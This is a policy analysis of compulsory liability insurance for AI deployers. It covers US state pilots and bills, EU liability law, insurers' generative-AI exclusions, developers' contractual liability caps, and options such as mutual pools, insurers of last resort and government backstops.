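Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, although the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The first phase was meant to cover only 250 patients, so still being in it after six months suggests either slow demand or a cautious regulator. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October and could be extended once, by up to a year. On 1 December the blog Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running, which implies that the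 state extended the agreement.

Utah has also expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

### Insurance as a condition of a licence

Iowa lawmakers have considered a rule much closer to the dental one. *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would license companies that operate certain kinds of medical AI. An applicant would have to prove that it had professional liability insurance "equivalent to that required for a human specialist in the same field". It would also need a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that the insurance didn't cover.

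The word "required" could be a problem because only a minority of US states make doctors carry malpractice insurance, and Iowa doesn't appear to be one of them. If the law doesn't require the human specialist to carry insurance, an equivalent policy could have a limit of zero. The new licensing board would probably look at what specialists usually buy, but a fixed minimum would be clearer.

The bill deals better with old claims. It requires "tail" cover, the American name for run-off cover, for Iowa's malpractice time limit plus one year. The length is ambiguous, because patients generally have two years to sue from discovering an injury and no more than six from the treatment. The cover might therefore have to last three years or seven, and only the longer period would protect a patient who discovered the harm late.

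Iowa would ask for more evidence of cover than Britain's General Dental Council usually asks of dentists at renewal. But if the board missed its deadline for deciding on an application, normally 90 days, the company could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the insurance and safety requirements. The state would then rely on a declaration for up to 90 days, much as the dental regulator does.

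The board could set a larger bond but might struggle to do so. Any rule that created a "material barrier to market entry" would need a two-thirds vote and substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and would have to be the least restrictive option. A company could argue that a $5 million bond did not meet these requirements.

The bill would also limit damages for pain and suffering while a company held its first, provisional licence, except in cases such as gross negligence. This would make cover cheaper when the state and the insurer knew least about how safe the AI was, but patients harmed in that period would bear more of the cost.

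Many tools would need neither a licence nor the insurance, because the bill exempts AI that only advises a professional who makes an independent decision. The X-ray clinic's software would probably be exempt because a radiologist still reads every scan. However, a radiologist who trusts the software too much could miss the tumour.

Iowa would rely on its licensing board for proof of safety. Companies would have to meet benchmarks based on the performance of a reasonably careful human professional. The benchmarks could include rates of missed diagnoses and false alarms. Companies would report their results every year, and the board could suspend a licence if safety got worse. These requirements would give the state far more information about the AI than the insurance certificate would.

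The bill closely resembles a model law from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank that wants states to license medical AI. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) presents insurance as a way to give patients "recourse", and argues that clear insurance and liability rules would also encourage investors. A company could support this kind of mandate because it comes with a licence, limited damages and a way to get paid by health insurers.

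ABC News reported that lawmakers in Idaho and elsewhere have also introduced bills to license AI medical services. State law on who pays for AI harm has moved more slowly. Many states introduced liability bills in 2026, but none had passed by midyear, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

Utah is now drafting permanent rules, which focus on liability. Under a 24 November draft, pilot agreements could not waive malpractice liability. If an AI system acted before a clinician reviewed its decision, anyone who controlled the system could be sued as a healthcare provider, and the patient could recover the full award from any one of them. Nonalgorithmic's account of the draft does not mention a duty to insure.

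If each controller were liable for the full damages, the choice of policy limit would be important. Suppose a court awarded $2 million for an error by an AI system that a developer and a small clinic both controlled. If the developer was bankrupt, the clinic could owe the whole amount, even if the developer was mostly at fault. It's unclear whether a hospital that only configured the system would count as a controller, though Nonalgorithmic notes that the draft doesn't rule it out.

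The draft is more lenient toward clinicians who use AI as an adviser. It would presume that they acted properly unless they could reasonably have detected the AI's error, and juries would decide what was detectable. Leaving this to juries could make premiums hard to set. In a Brown University experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 49% when they also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

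In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. An insurer could therefore expect to lose fewer cases if it made an independent first reading a condition of cover. That might also help radiologists find more bleeds, though the experiment measured only blame.

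### How the EU dropped compulsory insurance

The European Parliament's October 2020 resolution included a draft regulation. The draft distinguished a "frontend operator", which controls the use of an AI system and benefits from it, from a "backend operator", which supplies continuing technical support and data. The X-ray clinic would probably be the frontend operator and the software company the backend operator. Both would have needed insurance if the system was high-risk, although existing compulsory or voluntary cover could have counted if it extended to the AI.

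The Parliament paired strict liability with caps on compensation. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for death or physical injury, and €1 million for property damage or certain serious non-physical harm that led to financial loss. The caps would have helped insurers by limiting the cost of one incident, but people hurt by the same operation of a system would have had to share the capped amount. If one operation injured ten people who each lost €500,000, they would have received €200,000 each, and the other €3 million of their losses would have gone unpaid under this regime.

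It is less clear whether the cap would have limited the losses from a bad software update. If a faulty version misread scans in a hundred clinics, a court would have had to decide whether this was one operation of the system or thousands. Thousands of separate caps would have given an insurer little protection against correlated losses, the kind it fears most.

The European Commission did not follow the resolution, which was only a request. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 kept the need to prove fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach had caused the AI's harmful output. It contained no duty to insure and only required the Commission to reconsider strict liability and insurance five years after the rules took effect.

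In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this weaker proposal because it foresaw no agreement. That July, the law professor Andrea Bertolini argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, that high-risk systems should be subject to strict liability, with a single operator responsible. Naming one operator would also make clear who should hold the insurance, which the 2020 text had required from two.

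The revised Product Liability Directive will make developers liable for defective software, but it doesn't require them to carry insurance. A deployer is generally liable only if it substantially modifies the product, so the clinic usually wouldn't be liable. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but it wouldn't compensate someone for a job they lost because of biased recruitment software.

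The AI Act's delayed high-risk duties won't require developers or deployers to insure either. Those duties, which include human oversight and record-keeping, could help an injured person prove a claim. They could take effect as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Companies that test AI in the Act's regulatory sandboxes remain liable for harm to others but, as in Utah, the Act doesn't require them to insure.

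Some older EU rules apply to medical AI. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have "sufficient financial coverage" for their product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. The company that makes the X-ray software would have to comply, though it could use something other than insurance. National rules on professional indemnity often apply to clinics, but a general malpractice policy might exclude AI. Employers and lenders that use high-risk AI have no equivalent duty under EU law.

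The AI Act requires liability insurance only from the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These bodies must insure their assessment work unless a member state takes on the liability or carries out the assessments itself.

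## Could deployers buy the cover they would be told to hold?

Some deployers could buy this cover, but many would struggle to. US insurers have won permission to exclude generative AI from standard business policies, and the specialist policies that cover it are few and often narrow. Most deployers that have any cover for AI get it from older policies that don't mention it, so nobody can be sure what those policies would pay.

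### Permission to exclude

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording that most US insurers use for general liability policies. These policies cover a business against claims for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Since January 2026, ISO has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of claim. One narrower form excludes only defamation and similar harms, and another excludes injury or damage from a company's products and finished work.

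ISO defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether software that only flags X-rays does, though an insurer could argue that a flag is a response. A missed tumour would normally fall under the clinic's malpractice policy, so a similar exclusion in that policy would be a bigger risk to the clinic.

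The clauses exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, even if AI isn't the main cause. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that even incidental use may trigger the exclusion, whether the company built the tool or bought it. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed broader wording that excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose cover because the complaint alleges AI use, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

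Insurers have some reason to be nervous about covering AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of claims. More than 60 US insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

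*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) repeats the second figure, which counts filings, not policies as the title suggests. An insurer that files two forms in every state creates about 100 filing records before it changes any customer's policy.

Some insurers may never use their permission to exclude AI. AIG obtained it but says it has no current plans to use it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Most policies last a year, so one that began in December 2025 would normally gain the exclusion only at this month's renewal. Several large insurers filed early to be ready for the main renewal season, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends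 for 2026*. Others may hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive, or because they would rather charge extra for the risk.

One widely reproduced table makes the gap look larger than it is. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of business insurance, and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". But even if each risk were fully covered by just one type of policy, 98 combinations would be excluded, because each type is meant to cover only certain risks. The 22 remaining combinations are more informative. When the Geneva Association published the table in October 2025, general liability policies still covered injuries caused by AI defects, and employment policies covered discrimination by hiring software, but some AI risks had no cover under any of the eight types. The ISO forms could now remove the general liability cover for injuries.

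### Cover that nobody priced

Beyond general liability, Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds silent cover in cyber insurance, directors' insurance and the professional indemnity policies that a clinic or law firm would rely on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026.

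That figure comes from the broker Aon and can only be a rough estimate, because insurers rarely ask which customers use agents. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that the lead author's employer, AIUC, would gain if businesses stopped trusting their ordinary policies, which is another reason for caution. The estimate also leaves out simpler software, such as the clinic's.

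Underwriters may be too relaxed about this exposure. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, and underwriters may have chosen to insure the better-managed ones, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

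Insurance policies that don't mention AI already pay some AI claims, as the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey point out, and an injured patient is better off with such a "silent" policy than with one that excludes AI. But relying on silent cover is risky. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. If a company of Meta's size can misjudge its cover, a regulator checking a small clinic's certificate has little chance of knowing whether the policy satisfies a duty to insure against AI harm.

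Lloyd's of London dealt with a similar problem in cyber insurance in 2019 by ordering its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, with the rule phased in from January 2020. Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues want a similar deadline for AI. The first result would probably be more exclusions, as it was for cyber, but deployers would at least know which cover they needed to replace.

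Some British insurers already state explicitly that they cover AI. CFC, a London specialist, added this cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley covers customers who answer its governance questions. The American firms Coalition and AIUC also write explicit AI cover, so the contrast with the United States is only partial. But TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that Aon found insurers responding mainly with changes of wording and selective products, and found no broad new class of AI insurance.

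### How much specialists will cover

Armilla sells limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Either limit is plenty for a small clinic, because $25 million would pay for 83 claims of $300,000. Both are far too low for a bank or hospital group that uses AI throughout its business, and Trout and colleagues put them at a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need. Even OpenAI reportedly has only up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks.

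Small deployers are more likely to have trouble with eligibility and price. AXA XL's AI extension, launched in 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use someone else's service, such as ChatGPT. Most small businesses are in the second group. Rosanes adds that no insurer licensed by the customer's state (an "admitted" insurer) offers a replacement for the cover that the ISO forms remove. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

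Insurers keep limits low partly because customers who share a model could all claim at once. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $100 million if one popular model fails. The table shows how many users of that model the insurer could insure.

| Limit per customer | Customers, if every one claims the full limit | Customers, if a third claim the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
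| $1 million | 100 | 300 |
| $25 million | 4 | 12 |

Raising the compulsory minimum from $100,000 to $1 million would protect each victim better, but this insurer could then cover only a tenth as many deployers. More insurers would help if they brought their own capital, but they would help less if they all passed the risk to the same few reinsurers.

Trout and colleagues suggest stretching this capacity by excluding losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. Three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, so the exclusion would remove much of the danger of simultaneous claims. It would also leave deployers without cover for some of the losses they most need to insure. If a clinic's chatbot told a patient to ignore a serious symptom because the model invented a medical fact, the clinic's insurer could refuse to pay. The clinic might reply that its own faulty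 settings caused the error, and without detailed logs neither side could prove its case.

### What the developer won't pay

A deployer that can't insure a loss usually can't recover it from the developer either, because the developer's contract prevents it. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event.

Suppose a clinic pays $1,000 a month for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and a court awards the injured patient $600,000. The developer owes the clinic at most $12,000, so the clinic or its insurer must pay at least $588,000. If the accident happens after three months, the developer owes at most $3,000. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* points out that many providers also refuse to pay for consequential damages, the knock-on losses from a failure.

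The large developers promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of injury, discrimination or defamation. Their contracts typically don't guarantee how well the model will perform. CSIS reports that even large deployers accept these terms, because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

The cap limits what the clinic's insurer can recover from the developer after paying a claim. A motor insurer can pursue a software supplier for the full loss, but the clinic's insurer may get back only $12,000, so the clinic's premium has to cover faults that only the developer can fix. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract and could still try to sue the developer for negligence.

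The developer has little financial reason under this contract to prevent a $600,000 injury. Requiring deployers to insure could make this worse, because developers could defend the cap on the grounds that every customer is insured. Lawmakers could avoid this by overriding the cap when an insurer seeks to recover an injury payment from the developer.

### Making a thin market compulsory

An insurance requirement can shut businesses out of a market when insurers withdraw, as happened in shipping. Most major oil terminals admit only tankers with liability cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off that cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply. They intended that result, but requiring AI deployers to insure could have a similar effect by accident. If 10,000 clinics needed cover to use AI and insurers would accept only 3,000, the other 7,000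 would have to stop using it, even though many of them might be safe.

Lawmakers could keep more clinics open by accepting policies with broad exclusions, but some of those policies wouldn't pay for the harm that AI is most likely to cause. If the law banned those exclusions, insurers that relied on them might leave a market that already has few insurers, making cover harder for clinics to buy.

Price is the other difficulty. Suppose an insurer believes that a clinic's claims will average between £10,000 and £60,000 a year but can't tell where in that range the clinic falls. Leaving aside costs and profit, a cautious insurer charges £60,000. A clinic at the safe end then pays £50,000 more than its expected claims. If a clinic at the dangerous end spends £15,000 on checks that cut its expected claims to £20,000, it still pays £60,000 for cover. The safe clinic could decline voluntary insurance,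 but under a mandate it must pay or give up the software. If it gives up software that was finding tumours radiologists missed, patients lose out.

Insurance Europe, which represents the continent's national insurance associations, argues that compulsory cover suits only mature and uniform markets. Motor insurance qualifies because insurers have decades of claims from millions of drivers who do much the same thing. High-risk AI deployers include hospitals, lenders and recruiters, whose accidents have little in common. A minimum limit that suits a hospital could be far too high for a small recruiter. Insurers' opposition is more persuasive because a mandate would bring them new customers, although they may also fear that governments would then control their prices or make them accept every applicant.

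Supporters of a mandate reply that it would create the demand and data a mature market needs. Some of that demand already exists. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90% of corporate insurance buyers wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. But 10% of a £5,000 premium is only £500, so many might be unwilling to pay the real price. A mandate would make them buy, but it wouldn't give insurers more capital or make them willing to sell.

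The argument about data is stronger if insurers share what they learn. US competition law lets them pool loss data, but Trout and colleagues say they don't always do so. New insurance markets usually start with low limits and raise them as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI agents, because the agents change so quickly. Their report relies more on testing, which insurers can require without a mandate.

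Nuclear power is a partial counterexample to Insurance Europe's rule. When the United States set up its nuclear liability scheme in 1957, the industry was new and insurers had almost no accidents to study, but by the 1970s their prices were very accurate. Nuclear plants were fairly uniform, though, whereas AI deployers are varied and not well understood. The country has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one federal regulator.

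Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to grow without special help, as the cyber insurance market did. If they are right, deployers would find a mandate easier to meet over time, though cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### Sharing losses among deployers

Deployers that can't find an insurer could insure one another. If 200 clinics formed a pool and shared every loss equally, a £600,000 award would cost each £3,000. The clinic that caused the harm would pay no more than the others, so its incentive to be careful would almost vanish. The pool could restore that incentive by inspecting members, charging careless ones more and expelling the worst.

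US nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They created an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by a mutual that insured the plants' own losses and gave safer operators a discount. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have since fallen sharply. The operators had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Clinics have less reason to do so, because few patients would blame one clinic for a tumour missed at another.

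A pool of clinics could still bargain with a software company over contract terms and updates, which a single clinic can rarely do. But if all the clinics used the same software, one fault could bankrupt the pool. Trout and colleagues instead propose a mutual for the developers of the most advanced models. Its members could fix their own models, and each would have reason to press the others to do the same.

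### Cover for those whom everyone refuses

A law requiring insurance could also provide an insurer of last resort for deployers that other insurers turn away. Many US states have such an arrangement for motorists and divide rejected drivers among the insurers. With one for AI, a safe clinic would not have to close merely because no insurer understood its software.

A last-resort insurer could also keep dangerous clinics in business. If a clinic's claims averaged £200,000 a year and the insurer charged it £50,000, other policyholders or taxpayers would be paying the remaining £150,000. Michigan's old flat-fee fund for petrol tanks had this flaw. Charging the clinic the full £200,000 would preserve its incentive to improve, but it might then have to drop the software.

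An insurer of last resort would need to find out why other insurers had refused each applicant. It could then accept a clinic whose software passed an independent test but had no claims history, and reject one whose software failed. If it had to accept everyone, it would remove the threat of closure that gives a duty to insure much of its force.

### A government layer for catastrophes

Governments have sometimes backed private insurers against the largest losses. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. In a $20 billion accident, the government's share would be about $6.5 billion.

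In nuclear liability insurance, the layer funded by the whole industry does the most for safety, because each operator must contribute after an accident at any other company's plant. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies hold similar insurance, partly so that insurers would push them to invest in safety.

Copying the scheme for deployers would be harder. If a model failed, a levy on clinics would charge organisations that couldn't have repaired it, unlike a levy on developers. The government would also have to decide when the scheme applied. A reactor accident is easy to recognise, but a faulty model might cause small losses in thousands of businesses over several months. Vague wording could delay payments through litigation. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether a war exclusion applied to the NotPetya cyberattack, in a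 case worth about $1.4 billion, and settled only in January 2024.

Terrorism insurance offers a less demanding model. After IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market, the British government helped set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer, in 1993. When insurers in the United States started to exclude terrorism after the September 11 attacks, building projects halted and airlines whose lenders required the cover were grounded. The US government's 2002 backstop brought insurers back, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

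A free government backstop could do more harm to safety if it covered AI than if it covered terrorism. The owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist plot, but an AI developer can test an update before releasing it, and an insurer can limit how many customers it covers who use the same model. If taxpayers paid for every loss above $500 million, the insurer would have less reason to set that limit. The government could charge for its protection and require safety tests. It already bears some of the risk without being paid, since it would probably have to step in after a disaster even if it had promised nothing.

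Catastrophe bonds could shift part of the government's role to investors, who earn a high return but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Investors must put up the full sum in advance, which makes this protection expensive, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Bonds and a government layer would do little to help a small clinic that can't get a quote because insurers don't know how often its software misses tumours. Claims against the clinic would likely be far below $500 million, and the insurer would have to pay them all itself.

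## How far can the dental model be copied for AI deployers?

Lawmakers could copy the dental indemnity rule fairly easily for clinics and lenders, which already answer to specialist regulators, but not for ordinary employers that use AI to hire. Even for clinics, lawmakers would be copying the part of dental regulation that does least for safety. Dentists must also qualify, register, keep to a defined scope of work and meet a professional standard, and they can lose their careers if they don't. Few of these requirements have an equivalent for organisations that use AI.

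### What AI deployers have and lack

| Feature | In dentistry | Among AI deployers | Could lawmakers build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | The dentist who treated the patient | An organisation that relies on staff, software and suppliers | Partly, by making each deployer name a responsible manager |
| Register | Lists every practising dentist | Exists for some sectors, but not for AI use | Yes for clinics and lenders, at great cost for all employers |
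| Scope of practice | Depends on the professional's title | Depends on the product's approval or contract, if anything | Yes for narrow tools, but hardly for a general chatbot |
| Standard of care | What a competent dentist would do | Unsettled | Yes, as practice develops and test benchmarks improve |
| Removal | Ends the dentist's right to practise | Rare | Yes, by withdrawing permission to use the system |

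A dentist keeps the same registration when changing jobs, but the owners of a clinic that uses AI can close a company with a bad claims record and open another. Requiring the clinic to name a responsible manager would narrow this gap, but the manager would not have read the X-ray personally, as a dentist would.

Some legal scholars would treat the AI like an employee, whose employer pays for its mistakes. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, explain that this would be difficult in the United States because an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and no court has found that software can commit one. It is also unclear who the employer would be when one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third sells it and a clinic uses it.

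A register of AI deployers would be easier to create in sectors that already have a regulator. In England, dental practices and private clinics already register with the Care Quality Commission, and consumer lenders need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority. Either body could add a question about AI to its forms. No regulator licenses companies to recruit their own staff, so a register of employers that use hiring software would have to start from nothing.

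The standard of care is harder to copy. When a patient sues a dentist, other dentists can tell the court what a competent colleague would have done. Dentists have much less experience judging how closely to check an AI's work. Weil and colleagues also expect US courts to ask whether a company took reasonable precautions with an AI agent, but not whether it should have used one for the task at all. A clinic could therefore escape scrutiny for choosing a poor tool, even though that choice is the part of the risk it controls best.

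Removal would be a milder sanction for most deployers than for dentists. A clinic that loses permission to use its X-ray software can go back to reading scans without it, so a regulator could act sooner and on weaker evidence. But if the software itself is faulty, stopping one clinic would leave it running in the others that use it, and the regulator would need something closer to a product recall.

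AI is also easier to retest than a dentist. Testers can rerun the same 1,000 images after every software update, while dentists are not expected to resit their final exams whenever they take a training course. The dental regulator checks competence mainly when people join the register, so copying its timing for AI would waste the chance to test repeatedly.

### Who should have to insure?

Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only if an activity could cause serious harm, those responsible might be unable to pay, and insurers offered enough cover. They want lawmakers to show that each technology meets these conditions. A small dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays would probably meet the first two, but a national chain might not meet the second because it could have enough money to pay claims itself.

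The third condition is hard to check. CSIS notes that no US institution has a national map of which AI risks businesses can insure, because each state's insurance commissioner sees only the filings in that state. States could build this map cheaply from the filings they have already approved. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that the market will grow. If it does, waiting a few years would make this condition easier to meet, but it would not help patients harmed in the meantime.

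Whether the deployer or the developer should have to insure depends partly on what the victim can find out. Faure and Li imagine a restaurant robot that collapses and burns a customer. The developer is probably liable if the software was badly designed, and the restaurant if it ignored the instructions. The customer can't tell which happened, and this strengthens Faure and Li's case for requiring only the party that controls the activity to insure.

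An injured person can usually claim compensation more easily from the deployer than from the developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is relatively clear, while the American developer's is unsettled. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) points out that even a patient who won against a foreign developer might struggle to collect if the developer had few assets in the patient's country.

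Claimants tend to sue whoever has insurance. Weil and colleagues expect that requiring one company in a supply chain to carry insurance would give claimants a strong reason to sue that company. Compulsory insurance for deployers could therefore lead claimants to sue them over faults that only developers can fix. Weil and Arnold would let developers and users divide losses between themselves by contract, but not limit what injured outsiders can claim. That protects patients, but not a dental practice that has to accept a large software company's standard terms.

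For small deployers, the best arrangement is probably for the deployer's insurer to pay first and for the developer to prove that it can reimburse its share. This requires two policies, but each would cover a different part of the loss. The arrangement would also need a rule that stops developers from using their contracts to block reimbursement.

Weil argues that government officials respond more to political pressure than to financial incentives, so charging an NHS trust a higher premium might do little to change how it uses AI.

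### Fault or strict liability?

Strict liability would make insurers pay for more of the harm AI causes, because patients would no longer have to prove carelessness. Trout thinks insurers would then do more for safety. Weil and colleagues would apply strict liability to some AI harms, but suggest easing liability for self-driving cars if they prove safer than human drivers.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that patients could pay for the same protection twice. Suppose a clinic's AI injures ten patients a year, each injury costs £50,000, and only two can prove negligence. Strict liability would raise the insurer's annual payouts from £100,000 to £500,000. If the insurer spends 65p of every pound in premiums on claims, the clinic's premium would rise by about £615,000, or £31 for each of its 20,000 scans.

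Now suppose the patients' own health insurance would have covered £30,000 of each injury. Of the extra £400,000 in payments, £240,000 would go towards losses that were already insured. Unless the health insurers recovered that money and cut their prices, patients would pay twice to insure the same losses. Geistfeld argues that strict liability is worthwhile for patients only if it prevents enough injuries to justify the extra cost.

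This objection is strongest in countries where most people buy health insurance, and for injuries whose main cost is treatment. It is weaker for pain, which health insurance doesn't compensate, and for discrimination by hiring software, which hardly any job applicant is insured against.

Lawmakers could instead keep negligence but shift the burden of proof to the deployer. Faure and Li are less worried about making a deployer prove it was careful than about making it prove its AI didn't cause the harm. AI systems can be so opaque that nobody could prove this, so deployers would pay for injuries they had not caused, and insurers might refuse to cover them. If its AI missed a tumour, a clinic could rarely prove that the patient would have died anyway. A narrower rule could presume carelessness only when the clinic failed to keep the records that would settle the question.

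### What the policy would have to say

Dentists need only "appropriate" cover, but a rule for AI deployers would have to be more precise. It could list the harms the policy must cover and ban exclusions for errors in the underlying model.

The law should also specify whether the minimum limit applies to each claim or to the whole year. Suppose a bad update harms ten patients at one practice, and each is owed £300,000. They would get £100,000 each under a £1 million annual limit, but would be paid in full if the £1 million limit applied to each claim. Insurers would charge more for a per-claim limit because they could lose more.

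Trout reports that technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit each year for cover against professional errors. At those rates, £1 million of cover would cost roughly £3,000 to £30,000 a year. The average dental professional pays about £4,000 for personal indemnity, so a small practice might tolerate paying £3,000 but give up the software if cover cost £30,000.

A minimum insurance limit need not cap what the deployer owes. Faure and Li warn that a legal cap on damages could leave victims with less compensation and weaken the incentive to be careful.

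Lawmakers also have to decide who may provide the cover. Trout would require insurers to have a high financial-strength rating, partly to discourage weak ones from undercutting the rest. Trout would also bar large AI developers from using "pure captives", insurance companies that cover only their own parent. Faure and Li would accept captives and other forms of self-insurance, provided someone monitored whether the money was sufficient. They add that many hospitals already pool malpractice losses, and think this might suit AI diagnosis better than ordinary insurance because hospitals can monitor one another. A hospital chain's captive is good enough if lawmakers only want patients paid, but not if they also want an outsider to examine the software.

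Run-off cover would have to protect deployers that lose cover for past AI use while still in business, a problem that dentists rarely face. Suppose a practice uses an AI tool from 2027 to 2029 under claims-made policies, and in 2030 its insurer adds an AI exclusion. In 2031, a patient discovers that the tool missed a lesion in 2028. The practice is still open and insured, but its current policy won't pay. The law could prevent this by requiring each new policy to keep covering past AI use. Insurers could also spread the cost of run-off cover across annual premiums, because a practice that has closed may be unable to afford it.

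Victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer, as they can after a car crash, even if the deployer has broken the policy's terms. Faure and Li suggest a guarantee fund for cases where AI caused the harm but nobody can identify which system was responsible. The same fund could pay when a deployer had illegally gone without insurance, though insured deployers would probably finance it.

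When a dentist's cover lapses, the dentist has to tell the regulator. For AI, the law could put that duty on the insurer and keep the policy in force for 30 days after the notice so that patients stay protected. The software company could also refuse to renew a deployer's licence without proof of current insurance. This would be an easy way to enforce the insurance requirement because the company can switch off the software remotely, an option that doesn't exist for dentists. It would work less well for software that deployers run on their own computers.

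Insurers could be required to share their claims data, including the software version involved and the number of scans or decisions it handled. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to collect data faster than rivals. Compulsory sharing would weaken that motive, but it would also reduce the incentive to investigate claims carefully, so a regulator might need to specify how thorough investigations must be.

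### Rival proposals

The mandate that Trout argues against is close to compulsory insurance for deployers. It would require many developers and deployers to insure against everyday harms, with limits of about $100 million, and would let insurers write broad exclusions. Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for this business, but to make little effort to understand each customer and mostly wait for claims. Insurers would probably exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately, which would at least make it clear to businesses whether they were covered.

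This is more optimistic about the supply of insurance than the current market suggests, but the exclusions explain much of the difference, because insurers are more willing to sell policies that cover little. A stricter mandate would protect patients better, but fewer deployers would be able to get a quote.

Trout prefers requiring a handful of leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that governments encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers offer the cover jointly if the developers don't form one.

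Trout's opposition to a broad mandate is more persuasive than an insurer's support would be, because Trout's employer, AIUC, could gain customers from one. Other organisations funded the research. But Trout judges mandates mainly by how much harm they prevent, and a patient with a missed lesion would get nothing from a policy that covers only catastrophes.

The two kinds of mandate could coexist. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit. Deployers would then need no cover for those events, and their policies could focus on ordinary injuries.

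Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also focuses on leading developers, but wants insurers to replace the auditors that developers would otherwise choose and pay. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body that fire insurers backed in the 1890s. Those insurers paid when buildings burned, so they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Under Weil's proposal, insurers of AI developers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. They would reassess a developer after a major change, such as training a much more capable model, and handle ordinary updates through routine monitoring.

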